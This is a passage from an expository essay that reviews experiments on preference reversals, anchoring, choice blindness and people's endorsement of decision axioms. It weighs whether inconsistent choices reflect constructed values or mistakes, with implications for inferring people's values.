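The method gives a definite answer once she has the weights, but in this case the answer depends entirely on them, and Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in choosing them. The method also requires a common scale, so that a 9 means the same for the future mother as it does for her now. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* identifies a similar problem for theories that let a person's preferences break ties between possible lives. Since her preferences differ from one life to another, somebody still has to choose which life's preferences break the tie.

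It is hard to find an error in either kind of change. Maya believes nothing false whichever argument she hears first, and her final commitments are consistent. The new mother may have no false beliefs or regrets, and she need not have been wrong before, when a childless life suited her. Studies that follow people over years can measure how often their values change, but the change alone does not show that they were mistaken before or afterwards.

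But a lack of regret does not show that a change was for the better. Someone who tries heroin may also come to want more of it, and may still want it after learning every fact about the drug. Both the addict's new desire and the mother's would then pass Brandt's test. Railton's advisor could distinguish them if she cared more about health and independence than about the drug, but whether she did might depend on whether she had learned about heroin by taking it. Most people trust the mother and not the addict, largely because they already think that children are worth caring about and that addiction ruins lives.

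### Agreement among possible selves

Defenders of idealised values can accept much of this divergence. Whichever argument Maya heard first, she would be horrified to see her money burned. Carlsmith grants that almost none of a person's plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake even if those selves disagreed about much else. A commenter on Gwern's post suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives are incomparable. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, with possible selves in place of contexts. It would rank either of Maya's wills above burning the money, but would not rank leaving it to charity against leaving it to her children.

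Partial agreement of this kind is enough for many decisions, particularly about what to avoid. Yudkowsky relies on it when he makes it easier to stop things than to start them. He is even more cautious about what people should do for each other. He thinks a friend should extrapolate Fred's wishes only as far as Fred would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". The case for overruling Fred's request for box A is strong because Fred would agree as soon as he saw inside the boxes.

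An advisor who keeps to short steps that the person approves of is less likely to impose alien values on them. The steps can still lead to different places, since Maya would have approved of every step towards either will. Carlsmith thinks that where her possible selves disagree, she has to choose which of them to trust, if any, and that she partly creates her values by choosing instead of discovering them. Someone who is already confident that family comes first might reasonably refuse to let that conviction depend on which of two arguments she happens to hear first.

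## Experiments on whether preferences exist before the question is asked

Maya partly creates her values because sound arguments lead her toward different conclusions. Many psychologists think that people do something similar when they make more ordinary choices. People asked what a bottle of wine is worth to them often have no answer stored in memory, so they form one from whatever stands out at the time. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. Where these psychologists are right, there was no earlier preference for a bias to distort or for an observer to recover.

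### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. Each pair had a P bet, with a high probability of a modest win, and a $ bet, with a lower probability of a large win.

| | Win | Lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
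| $ bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

In their first experiment, 173 students imagined playing the bets and chose one from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket for each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet. The opposite inconsistency was rare. The students reported preferences just as strong in the pairs where they reversed as in the others, so they were not simply indifferent.

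On average, they priced the $ bets $3.56 above the average payoff and the P bets 7 cents below it. A student who did this with the pair above would ask $7.50 for the $ bet and $3.88 for the P bet. The student would therefore have priced the $ bet higher but chosen the P bet. An experimenter could sell the student the $ bet for $7.50, trade it for the P bet, which the student prefers, and then buy the P bet back for $3.88. The student would end up with neither bet and $3.62 less.

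Ranking two bets one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when naming prices for them is harder to defend than Allais's pattern. Buchak's theory lets a person care about a guaranteed minimum, but it still requires the same ranking in both cases.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough, while people who choose between two bets have no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this. Raising the $ bet's prize relative to the P bet's made people more likely to set a higher price on the $ bet but had no effect on their choices. The size of the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices.

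In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money and had three chances to answer each question. Six reversed whenever they had chosen the P bet, and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then urged these eleven to be consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three after he explained the money pump, but two refused. One student said that choosing and pricing are "two different models" and that he would not change them.

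Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit these results as applied to economics. They suspected that people had too little reason to answer carefully, so they compared students who received a flat fee with students who could win or lose money on their answers. When students on a flat fee chose the P bet, they still put a higher price on the $ bet 56% of the time. Students with money at stake did so 70% of the time.

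A defender of true preferences could still say that people's choices reflect those preferences and only their prices are distorted. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found some support for this in 1990, when they traced about two-thirds of reversals to people pricing the $ bet above a sum of cash they would have chosen over it. But the experiment with 49 pairs showed that choosing also gives some features of a bet more weight than pricing does, and it is not obvious that this weight is correct.

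The problem extends beyond these bets. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of people's attitudes to risk from 166 papers and found that the estimates vary systematically with the method of asking, even though equivalent methods should reveal the same preferences.

### Sensible prices around an arbitrary number

People can also be consistent without having had a preference beforehand. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay. They could end up buying one of the products, so they had a reason to answer carefully. These are the average prices they named for four of the products.

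| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

The students with the highest numbers would pay about three times as much as those with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. The digits anchored the prices but not how students ranked the products, a pattern Ariely and colleagues call coherent arbitrariness.

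They explain it by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A woman might be willing to pay something between $5 and $30 for the average wine. If her digits are 25, her existing preferences don't determine whether she should accept a price of $25. Once she says yes, however, she has set a precedent, and the rare wine must be worth more than $25 to her.

Students might have taken the number as a hint about market prices, so the next experiments used an annoying noise with no market price. The researchers played it for 30 seconds to 132 people, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups asked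 for more when the noise was longer, in about the same proportions, and their prices did not converge over nine rounds of practice.

If an engineer fitted the Boltzmann-rational model to one of these listeners, the fit would show few errors and yield a precise rate of exchange between money and quiet, because the listener reliably asks for more money for more noise. For a listener in the other group, the rate would be equally precise but about 50% different. The consistency of each person's later answers is therefore no evidence that the rate existed before the first question. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembered all their choices and tried to be consistent would never contradict themselves, however arbitrary the first choice was. Lu, Nieznański and Obidziński (2023), in *The Effects of Expected Value and Episodic Memory on Preference*, found that people who correctly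 recalled which bet they had chosen were less likely to reverse their preference when they priced it, which is direct evidence that memory matters.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, argues that people sometimes don't even know whether they would like an experience. The researchers asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them $2. All the students then learned that the reading was free. Of those who had been asked about paying, 35% wanted to attend, compared with 8% of those who had been asked about being paid.

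### Weaker results for anchored prices

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect on prices. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak anchoring with ordinary products and none with lotteries. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. In another large experiment, people considered selling a bottle of wine at a plainly random price, which had no detectable effect on the price they then asked for it.

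Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, pooled the earlier data and added new replications because the results for willingness to pay were so inconsistent. Anchoring of factual estimates, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations, replicates much more reliably. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds a large average effect across the literature, even after correcting for publication bias, but also evidence that the effect shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake.

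The original experiments were persuasive because they used random numbers, which carry no information about quality, and real payments, which discourage careless answers. But the threefold differences between the business students are probably a poor guide to how far an arbitrary number usually moves a price. The argument about consistency still holds, because it requires only that some first answers are arbitrary and that later ones follow from them. How often this happens outside the laboratory is much less certain than the 2003 results suggested.

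### Defending a choice one did not make

If people retrieve their preferences from memory, they should notice when someone attributes the opposite preference to them. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested this in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed at the time in only 13% of these trials. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

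The researchers named the effect choice blindness. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people still miss the switch when experimenters take account of attention, engagement with the task and social pressure. The Lund University group's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) reports the effect for monetary gambles and for jam and tea in a supermarket. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half.

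Experiments with jam test preferences that few people hold strongly. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions instead. In the study, 160 people rated 12 statements about moral principles or current controversies in a paper survey. When a participant turned the page, a strip of paper came away, leaving two statements with the opposite meaning beside the participant's original ratings. The experimenter then asked the participant to read some answers aloud and explain them. 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

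People who accept a switched answer may still have had a view. They may have assumed they misread the statement, or trusted the paper more than their memory. But it is harder to explain how they could then give fluent reasons for the switched answer. If people can justify an answer they never gave, the reasons they give for their real answers are weak evidence of what led to them. This matters for Hausman's use of Joe's regrets, and for any AI system that asks people to explain their choices.

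The altered attitudes can also last. In *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg studied political views close to real elections. In one experiment, 140 people answered questions about political issues and were then shown their answers with some reversed. They corrected only half of the changes. A week later, their views on the same issues were still shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was much larger if the experimenters had asked them to give arguments. A second experiment, with 232 people, had the same result. People who scored higher on analytical thinking corrected more of the changes, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

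A week is short compared with a lifetime of voting, and participants immediately rejected half of the reversals. Still, the experiment poses a problem for learning people's values by asking them to reflect, because giving arguments is a large part of reflection, and here it strengthened a view that originated in a trick by the experimenters.

### Does practice reveal preferences?

Charles Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals with monetary incentives, proposed in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that people do have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to discover them. Under this discovered preference hypothesis, inconsistencies are beginners' mistakes. Values would then be both stable and separable from biases, since an observer could wait until people had enough experience and then trust their choices.

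Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people price bets in repeated auctions and found, encouragingly, that after five rounds most prices agreed with the person's choices. People also stop reversing after an experimenter has used a money pump on them, and this carries over to new bets. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that ordinary shoppers rarely encounter money pumps outside confidence tricks.

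Loomes and colleagues also suspected that auctions could make people look consistent by bringing buyers' and sellers' prices closer together, even if no one had discovered a preference. In a second-price selling auction, the person with the lowest asking price sells at the second-lowest price. If five people ask for $3, $4, $6, $7 and $9, the price is $4, well below the median of $6. Anyone unsure what to ask may take the price as a cue and ask for less next time. In a buying auction, the price comes from near the top of the bids, so unsure buyers may bid more next time. Loomes and colleagues cite an experiment with coffee mugs that tests whether prices converge because people follow this cue or because they discover their preferences. In groups of ten, the gap between buyers and sellers narrowed when the second price applied, but widened when the ninth did.

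In one experiment, 175 people priced two bets over six rounds of auctions in which the middle bid set the price. The P bet gave an 81% chance of £4, and the $ bet gave a 19% chance of £18. Participants priced the bets both as buyers and as sellers, and at the end they chose between the two.

| Inconsistent people, out of 175 | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet, set a higher selling price for the $ bet | 49 | 42 |
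| Chose the $ bet, set a higher selling price for the P bet | 10 | 19 |
| Chose the P bet, offered more to buy the $ bet | 39 | 41 |
| Chose the $ bet, offered more to buy the P bet | 10 | 12 |

As Plott would predict, practice reduced the gap between buying and selling prices, and by the sixth round the gap between the market prices was no longer statistically significant. But about as many people contradicted their own choices at the end as at the beginning, so practice had not given them a consistent ranking of the two bets.

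Ariely and colleagues had also tested markets, by auctioning the annoying noise to groups whose members had all considered the same price, either 10 cents or a dollar. Members of each group gradually came to agree on a price, but the groups with different anchors did not converge. Someone who saw only one group's prices settle might well have concluded that its members were discovering what the noise was worth to them.

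### Experienced traders and careful procedures

The best evidence for Plott's hypothesis comes from people who trade for a living. In a 2003 study, List gave visitors to a sports memorabilia show one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. The two were worth about the same, so if ownership made no difference, about half of the visitors should have swapped. Roughly 45% of dealers did, as did 47% of ordinary collectors who traded often, but only 7% of those who rarely traded. In a later study with mugs and chocolate bars, which the dealers did not deal in, they again swapped nearly half of the time.

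People who dislike parting with things may avoid becoming dealers, so dealers' weaker attachment to their goods might not come from experience. List tested this in 2011 by randomly giving some traders more experience, and found that it weakened their attachment to what they had. Experience therefore seems to explain at least part of the difference.

It is less clear that experience reveals a preference. Dealers learn to see goods as stock, and they can check their valuations against a resale price, just as energy customers can use their bills. Experience also does not remove every anomaly. In an earlier study, List found that even professional dealers could value a set of good sports cards more highly than the same set with some inferior cards added.

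Plott and Kathryn Zeiler tested whether experimental procedures make people seem to value an item more once they own it. In 2005 they gave people thorough training, paid practice and anonymity, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs disappeared. In *Exchange Asymmetries Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Endowment Effect Theory and Prospect Theory?* (2007) they studied swaps. When they removed cues such as the suggestion that the experimenter had chosen the item as a gift, people were no longer reluctant to trade what they had been given, but the reluctance returned under the usual procedure.

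These results make it doubtful that the sellers in the original mug experiment had a deep aversion to loss. However, when Andrea Isoni, Loomes and Sugden used the 2005 procedures in 2011, they also found no gap for mugs but found a persistent one for lotteries.

### Which preferences are most easily constructed

Construction effects are strongest when people have to put a number on something they seldom price, or trade off very different things. Long-shot bets and the noise both fit this description. People can disagree much more about the price of a one-in-three chance of $16 than about the price of a P bet that almost certainly pays $4. The effect also occurs when the number isn't a sum of money. When Ariely and colleagues had 59 people choose between hearing the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink, those who had first considered one minute of noise would bear an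 average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes.

Rankings are steadier than prices, especially among similar things. In another of their experiments, 90 students priced longer bursts of the noise after considering a sum taken from their social security numbers. Students with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers for $3.55. But when they ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or finding that the milk was off, the two groups put it in about the same place. A sample of 90 could miss a small effect on rankings, but the effect on prices was large. There is also little sign that people construct their preferences for familiar goods such as mugs once they understand the procedure, and for goods with a resale price there is less sign of it among people who trade them often.

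It is harder to tell whether moral and political attitudes exist before the question is asked. When experimenters reverse people's answers, people defend the reversed answers surprisingly often, but they also reject many of them. Most of the studies tested single statements rather than the broad commitments behind them.

Experimenters also tend to pick options that are close in value, because a clear favourite would hide the effect they are looking for. Lichtenstein and Slovic, for example, paired bets with similar average payoffs. Results from such experiments therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all preferences people construct. Some preferences are obvious without an experiment, such as preferring to read a good book over being attacked by an animal, but people seldom need help with choices that easy. A doctor deciding between a safe treatment and a risky one for an unconscious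 patient needs to know how much safety the patient would give up for a better chance of recovery, and these experiments shifted trade-offs of that kind most easily.

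## Experiments on whether irrational choices are mistakes or preferences

If the patient were awake, the doctor could show the patient the conflicting answers and ask which one to keep. Savage asked himself this kind of question when he gave up Gamble 4, and researchers have since asked it of many ordinary people. If people who see that they have broken an axiom usually want to repair their choices, that is good evidence that their errors are distinct from their values, and no observer has to decide what counts as an error. If they usually stand by their choices, the violations look more like part of what they care about.

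### Arguing with people about Savage's axiom

Slovic and Tversky ran an early experiment of this kind in 1974. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's, which test the sure-thing principle. This principle, Savage's version of independence, requires people to ignore any tickets that pay the same whichever gamble they pick. Those who had broken it then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's pattern. When everyone chose again, breaking the principle was still more common than obeying it.

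The sample was tiny and no money was at stake, so Steven Humphrey and N.-Y. Kruse repeated the test half a century later with 147 people and real prizes.

| | Obeyed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed it at first, then read Allais's case | 54 | 33 |
| Broke it at first, then read Savage's case | 32 | 28 |

The number of people breaking the principle barely changed, from 60 to 61, because conversions in the two directions cancelled out. Savage's argument converted 53% of the people who read it, and Allais's converted 36%. The violations also became more orderly. Before the arguments, Allais's pattern and its opposite were about equally common, but afterwards 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the opposite, for which nobody has offered a good argument.

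Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais was right and that breaking the principle can be reasonable. Their results do suggest that people are more willing to give up a violation when it has no rationale. But 65 of the 147 people changed sides after reading a single argument. Some of them would probably have switched anyway, because people often answer the same question about gambles differently the second time. The rest either discovered what they had preferred all along or were persuaded of something new, and the experiment can't show which.

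### Letting an axiom make the choice

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to find out what people thought of the axioms before hearing arguments for them. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, subjects saw a series of rules, with coloured circles standing for unspecified gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine a later choice or to make that choice themselves, knowing that the decision could affect their pay. Six of the rules were standard axioms, and another six were the same axioms reversed. For example, one reversed axiom required someone who preferred A to B and B to C to take C over A. On average, about 85% of subjects let a standard axiom determine their choice, and about 10% let a reversed one do so. Most subjects were therefore not just agreeing to any rule they were shown.

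In the second stage, subjects made 33 choices between gambles, many taken from earlier studies in which people had often broken the axioms. Endorsing an axiom did not make subjects more likely to follow it. Those who had endorsed an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not endorsed it, a difference that could easily be chance.

In the third stage, the screen showed each axiom a subject had endorsed next to the choices that conflicted with it. The subject could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both, or change nothing. The experimenters did not recommend any of these options.

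| Rule | What it requires | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same choice comes up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, also pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
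| Branch independence | If two gambles share a possible outcome, replacing it in both does not change your choice | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change your choice | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | Pick the gamble with the better chance of reaching every level of prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | | 47% | 13% | 37% |
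| All reversed axioms | | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, subjects made some other change, such as switching to choices that still broke the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person would not keep it after understanding what the axiom implies. By that definition, subjects identified a mistaken choice in 47% of conflicts and a mistaken endorsement in 13%. In over a third of conflicts, they kept endorsing the axiom and breaking it.

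The reversed axioms show how often subjects could have changed their choices simply to follow a rule on a screen. When subjects removed a conflict with a standard axiom, they did it by changing their choices 79% of the time, compared with 36% for a reversed axiom. The content of the rule therefore mattered a great deal, but some people changed their choices to fit even a rule that makes little sense.

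The weakest results include those for independence, the axiom that Savage and Allais disagreed about. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people, of whom 75% endorsed independence and 25% endorsed its reverse. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its reverse at the same rate. This makes it hard to interpret the revisions towards independence as corrections of mistakes.

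The online subjects also took a test of cognitive reflection, in which the obvious answer to each question is wrong. Among those with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. If everybody accepted independence after careful thought, one would expect the high scorers to drop it less often than the low scorers, though the correlation has several possible explanations.

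It would be equally wrong to treat every conflict that people left unresolved as a considered preference. Stochastic dominance was the most popular axiom, endorsed by 90% of subjects, and even Allais thought that a rational person should obey it. Yet subjects left about half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Some subjects were probably tired. In another version of the experiment, they had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, which led them to endorse more axioms and gave them more conflicts to deal with. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last.

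### Which axioms do people want to obey?

Researchers have often cited this experiment as evidence that violations of the axioms are generally mistakes. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found support for a narrower claim. The original analysis pooled the axioms, which gave more weight to axioms with more test questions and to people who had broken many axioms. Bayle and colleagues corrected for this and compared each axiom with its own reverse. Subjects were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit the standard version for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

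The results for the other four axioms are less conclusive than they appear. Only 5% of the original subjects endorsed the reverse of consistency, so only seven conflicts arose between that reversed axiom and subjects' choices. Subjects usually changed their choices to fit consistency, but seven conflicts are too few to show whether they would have done the same for its reverse. The result for independence is more informative because the online study recorded hundreds of conflicts with both the axiom and its reverse.

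Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, which tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. People who had endorsed the axiom and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the reversed axiom. This confirms that people prefer the real axiom to its opposite, but they left most of their violations uncorrected, even though this was one of the two axioms with the best support. About half of this sample had endorsed the reversed axiom, compared with 12% of the original laboratory sample, so many may not have been paying close attention.

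Bayle and colleagues give two explanations for why people rarely correct violations of independence. People may reject the axiom, in which case the violation expresses a value. Or they may not see that they have broken it, because it involves mixtures of gambles, which are hard to think about. In that case the violation is a mistake. Both explanations predict that people will leave their choices alone, so a low rate of correction is not evidence for one over the other.

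To make the axioms easier to see, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, broke independence down into six simpler rules and asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing retirement savings. One of the rules requires people to choose the same way whether an investment appears as a series of chances or as a single set of overall probabilities. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in each case. The student could then change either answer, both or neither.

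Two to four weeks later, 237 students returned for a second session. Their answers were inconsistent in 22.4% of possible cases at the start and in 8.4% by the end of the second session. Preference cycles fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. But students kept breaking one rule, that a choice should not depend on outcomes that could have happened but did not. This is close to the regret over a lost fortune that could justify Allais's pattern.

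Benjamin and colleagues also invited students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students changed their answers in 1.9% of these cases, compared with 46.0% for inconsistent pairs, so they were not changing answers just because they were asked to reconsider. However, a student who mainly wanted to look consistent would also have left the consistent pairs alone.

### Counting people who never wanted the axiom

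Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider their choices only if they had endorsed an axiom and then broken it. They did not ask people who had rejected an axiom and then broken it to reconsider, although those who would have defended their choice are the clearest case of intentional violation. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues included such people in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

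The main analysis covers 237 subjects in Bonn and four axioms: stochastic dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. A violation was classified as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and making choices that fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Each person's behaviour on each axiom counted as one case. Of these cases, 59% involved no violation, 25% fitted one of the two definitions, and 16% were unclear. About 70% of the classifiable violations were intentional.

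Herweg and colleagues also tried to classify their subjects but could not place 55% of them, often because the person had treated different axioms differently or had endorsed an axiom while still breaking it. Of the rest, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke axioms only by mistake, and 52% (less than a quarter of all subjects) broke them only intentionally.

They displayed the gambles so that subjects could see what each would pay on the same draw. This can reveal a reason for breaking an axiom, as in this pair:

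| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble L1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble L2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of €30. L1 has a 62% chance of at least €9 and L2 has a 58% chance, so stochastic dominance requires people to pick L1. But the last column shows that someone who picks L1 could get nothing on a draw where L2 would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid regretting that has a reason to pick L2.

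To test whether this display caused the disagreement between the two experiments, Herweg and colleagues gave 112 more people the same gambles in the plain format that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used, which lists each gamble's prizes in order of size. The share of intentional violations stayed about the same for three axioms. Nobody violated stochastic dominance with the plain lists, although 52% of subjects had done so at least once with the original displays. At least some of that 52% had probably failed to notice that one gamble was better.

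Which participants are counted makes a much larger difference. When Herweg and colleagues excluded those who had not initially endorsed the axiom, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the share of classifiable violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom.

| Axiom | Intentional share, everyone | Intentional share, initial endorsers only |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
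| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Leaving out the people who reject an axiom biases the count towards mistakes. Including them has a drawback too, because declining to let a rule choose for you is not the same as rejecting the rule. Someone who agrees with transitivity and expects to obey it may still prefer to make their own choices. If that person then violates it by mistake and doesn't revise anything, Herweg and colleagues record an intentional violation. If someone who had endorsed transitivity does the same, they record the case as unclear. In about 71% of the violations they call intentional, the person had declined the axiom at the start and never changed that decision. In the other 29%, the person had endorsed the axiom and dropped it after seeing their own choices, which is stronger evidence of a considered rejection.

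Some of the gap remains even among people who initially endorsed the axioms. Herweg and colleagues left out the reversed axioms, whose presence may have made the standard ones look better by contrast, and average endorsement was 61% rather than 85%. They called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules and did not tell subjects that their choices were inconsistent. They also let people revise all the choices related to an axiom together, so someone who had broken it repeatedly could see a pattern. Any of these changes could have made people more willing to stand by their choices, but nobody has yet varied them one at a time.

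### Removing the risk and keeping the difficulty

Another approach is to look for the same behaviour in a task with an objectively right answer, rather than rely on people's opinions of their own choices. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, did this for the patterns that prospect theory describes. People tend to undervalue likely gains and overvalue unlikely ones, do the reverse with losses, and give losses more weight than gains. Bleichrodt and his colleagues wanted doctors to remove these same patterns as biases.

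Oprea asked people to put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. As a lottery, the set paid whatever was in one box opened at random. As a "mirror" of that lottery, it paid the average of all the boxes, which is

0.90 × $25 + 0.10 × $0 = $22.50.

The mirror has no risk, so it is worth exactly $22.50 to anyone who prefers more money to less. A dislike of risk might explain why someone values the lottery at $18, but it can't explain valuing the mirror at $18, which is an error.

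People misvalued the mirrors in the same directions as the lotteries and by roughly as much. They also gave extra weight to negative amounts in mirrors that could not produce a loss at the relevant prices. Those who showed the patterns most strongly with mirrors tended to do so with lotteries too. Oprea concludes that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of combining many amounts into one value, and that economists should not treat them as preferences when judging people's welfare. If he is right, this bias can be separated from people's values, because the error still appears when the risk is removed.

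*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the data and argues that most subjects had not understood the task. In the training questions, 75% made at least one error, and errors were more common for mirrors than for lotteries. Subjects also chose plainly worse options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. Banki and colleagues attribute the match between mirrors and lotteries to these confused subjects. Someone who thinks that a mirror is a lottery will value it like one, which reveals nothing about why people value lotteries as they do. Among the 25% who made no errors in training, the median valuation of mirrors was correct, while valuations of lotteries still showed the patterns of prospect theory.

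In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea accepts that the pattern disappears at the median for careful subjects but shows that it remains at the mean. The median can be exactly right even if many people are wrong, as long as enough others answer correctly. The careful subjects' remaining errors still leaned strongly in the direction prospect theory predicts. This shows that people can make such errors even when no risk is involved, but not that the errors explain most of what the same people do with lotteries, since the typical careful subject valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries differently.

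In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a larger sample of more than 4,000 subjects. They studied aversion to small risks and the common-ratio effect, the pattern in Yudkowsky's version of Allais's problem. People prefer a certain prize to a larger one that is only likely, but often switch when the chances of winning each are reduced by the same proportion. They checked whether each subject had understood each task, and in some versions they stressed that the riskless tasks involved no risk. Among subjects who were not confused, both patterns remained strong in the risky tasks but were much weaker in the riskless ones. This supports Banki and colleagues' main point, though for a somewhat different set of patterns.

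The same study compared three ways of finding choices that could be improved, and they gave conflicting answers.

| Method | What it implies about aversion to small risks and the common-ratio effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether people misunderstood the options | Not mistakes | Misses many errors in riskless tasks, where the right answer is known |
| Treat low confidence as a sign of error | Choices that lack these patterns are the suspect ones | People may feel unsure because the gamble could turn out badly, or because they like both options about equally |
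| Look for the same patterns in riskless tasks | Mistakes | Confused people treat the riskless tasks as risky |

Bernheim and colleagues note that economists can often prove that someone misunderstood the options, and sometimes that they failed to pick the best one by their own criteria. But they find it unclear what evidence could prove that a person who understood everything and chose well by their own criteria should have had different criteria. Comparing choices with riskless tasks can therefore reveal arithmetic errors, but it can't show that caution is an error.

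### When random slips look like a preference

Some inconsistent choices may express neither a value nor a systematic bias. Suppose that everybody follows expected utility theory except for random slips, and that their slips follow the Boltzmann-rational model. They all slightly prefer Yudkowsky's certain $24,000 to his 33/34 chance of $27,000, by a gap in utility of d. In the second pair, every probability is 0.34 times as large, so the gap shrinks to 0.34d. If beta times d is 2, the model gives these probabilities:

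| | Chance of picking $24,000 | Chance of picking $27,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First pair (gap d) | 88% | 12% |
| Second pair (gap 0.34d) | 66% | 34% |

About 30% of people (0.88 × 0.34) will pick the certain $24,000 and then the long shot at $27,000, the pattern that seems to violate the theory. Only about 8% (0.12 × 0.66) will do the opposite. An experimenter would see many violations, mostly in one direction, even though no one in this example has preferences that violate the axiom. People make more mistakes in the second pair only because the options are closer together.

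McGranaghan and colleagues made this argument in 2024 and proposed a way around the problem. They asked 900 people online to give valuations that would make the two options in each pair equally good. Random errors should raise these valuations about as often as they lower them, so the errors should not create a lopsided pattern. The valuations showed no systematic common-ratio preference, and the researchers showed how noise could still produce the usual effect when the same people made choices.

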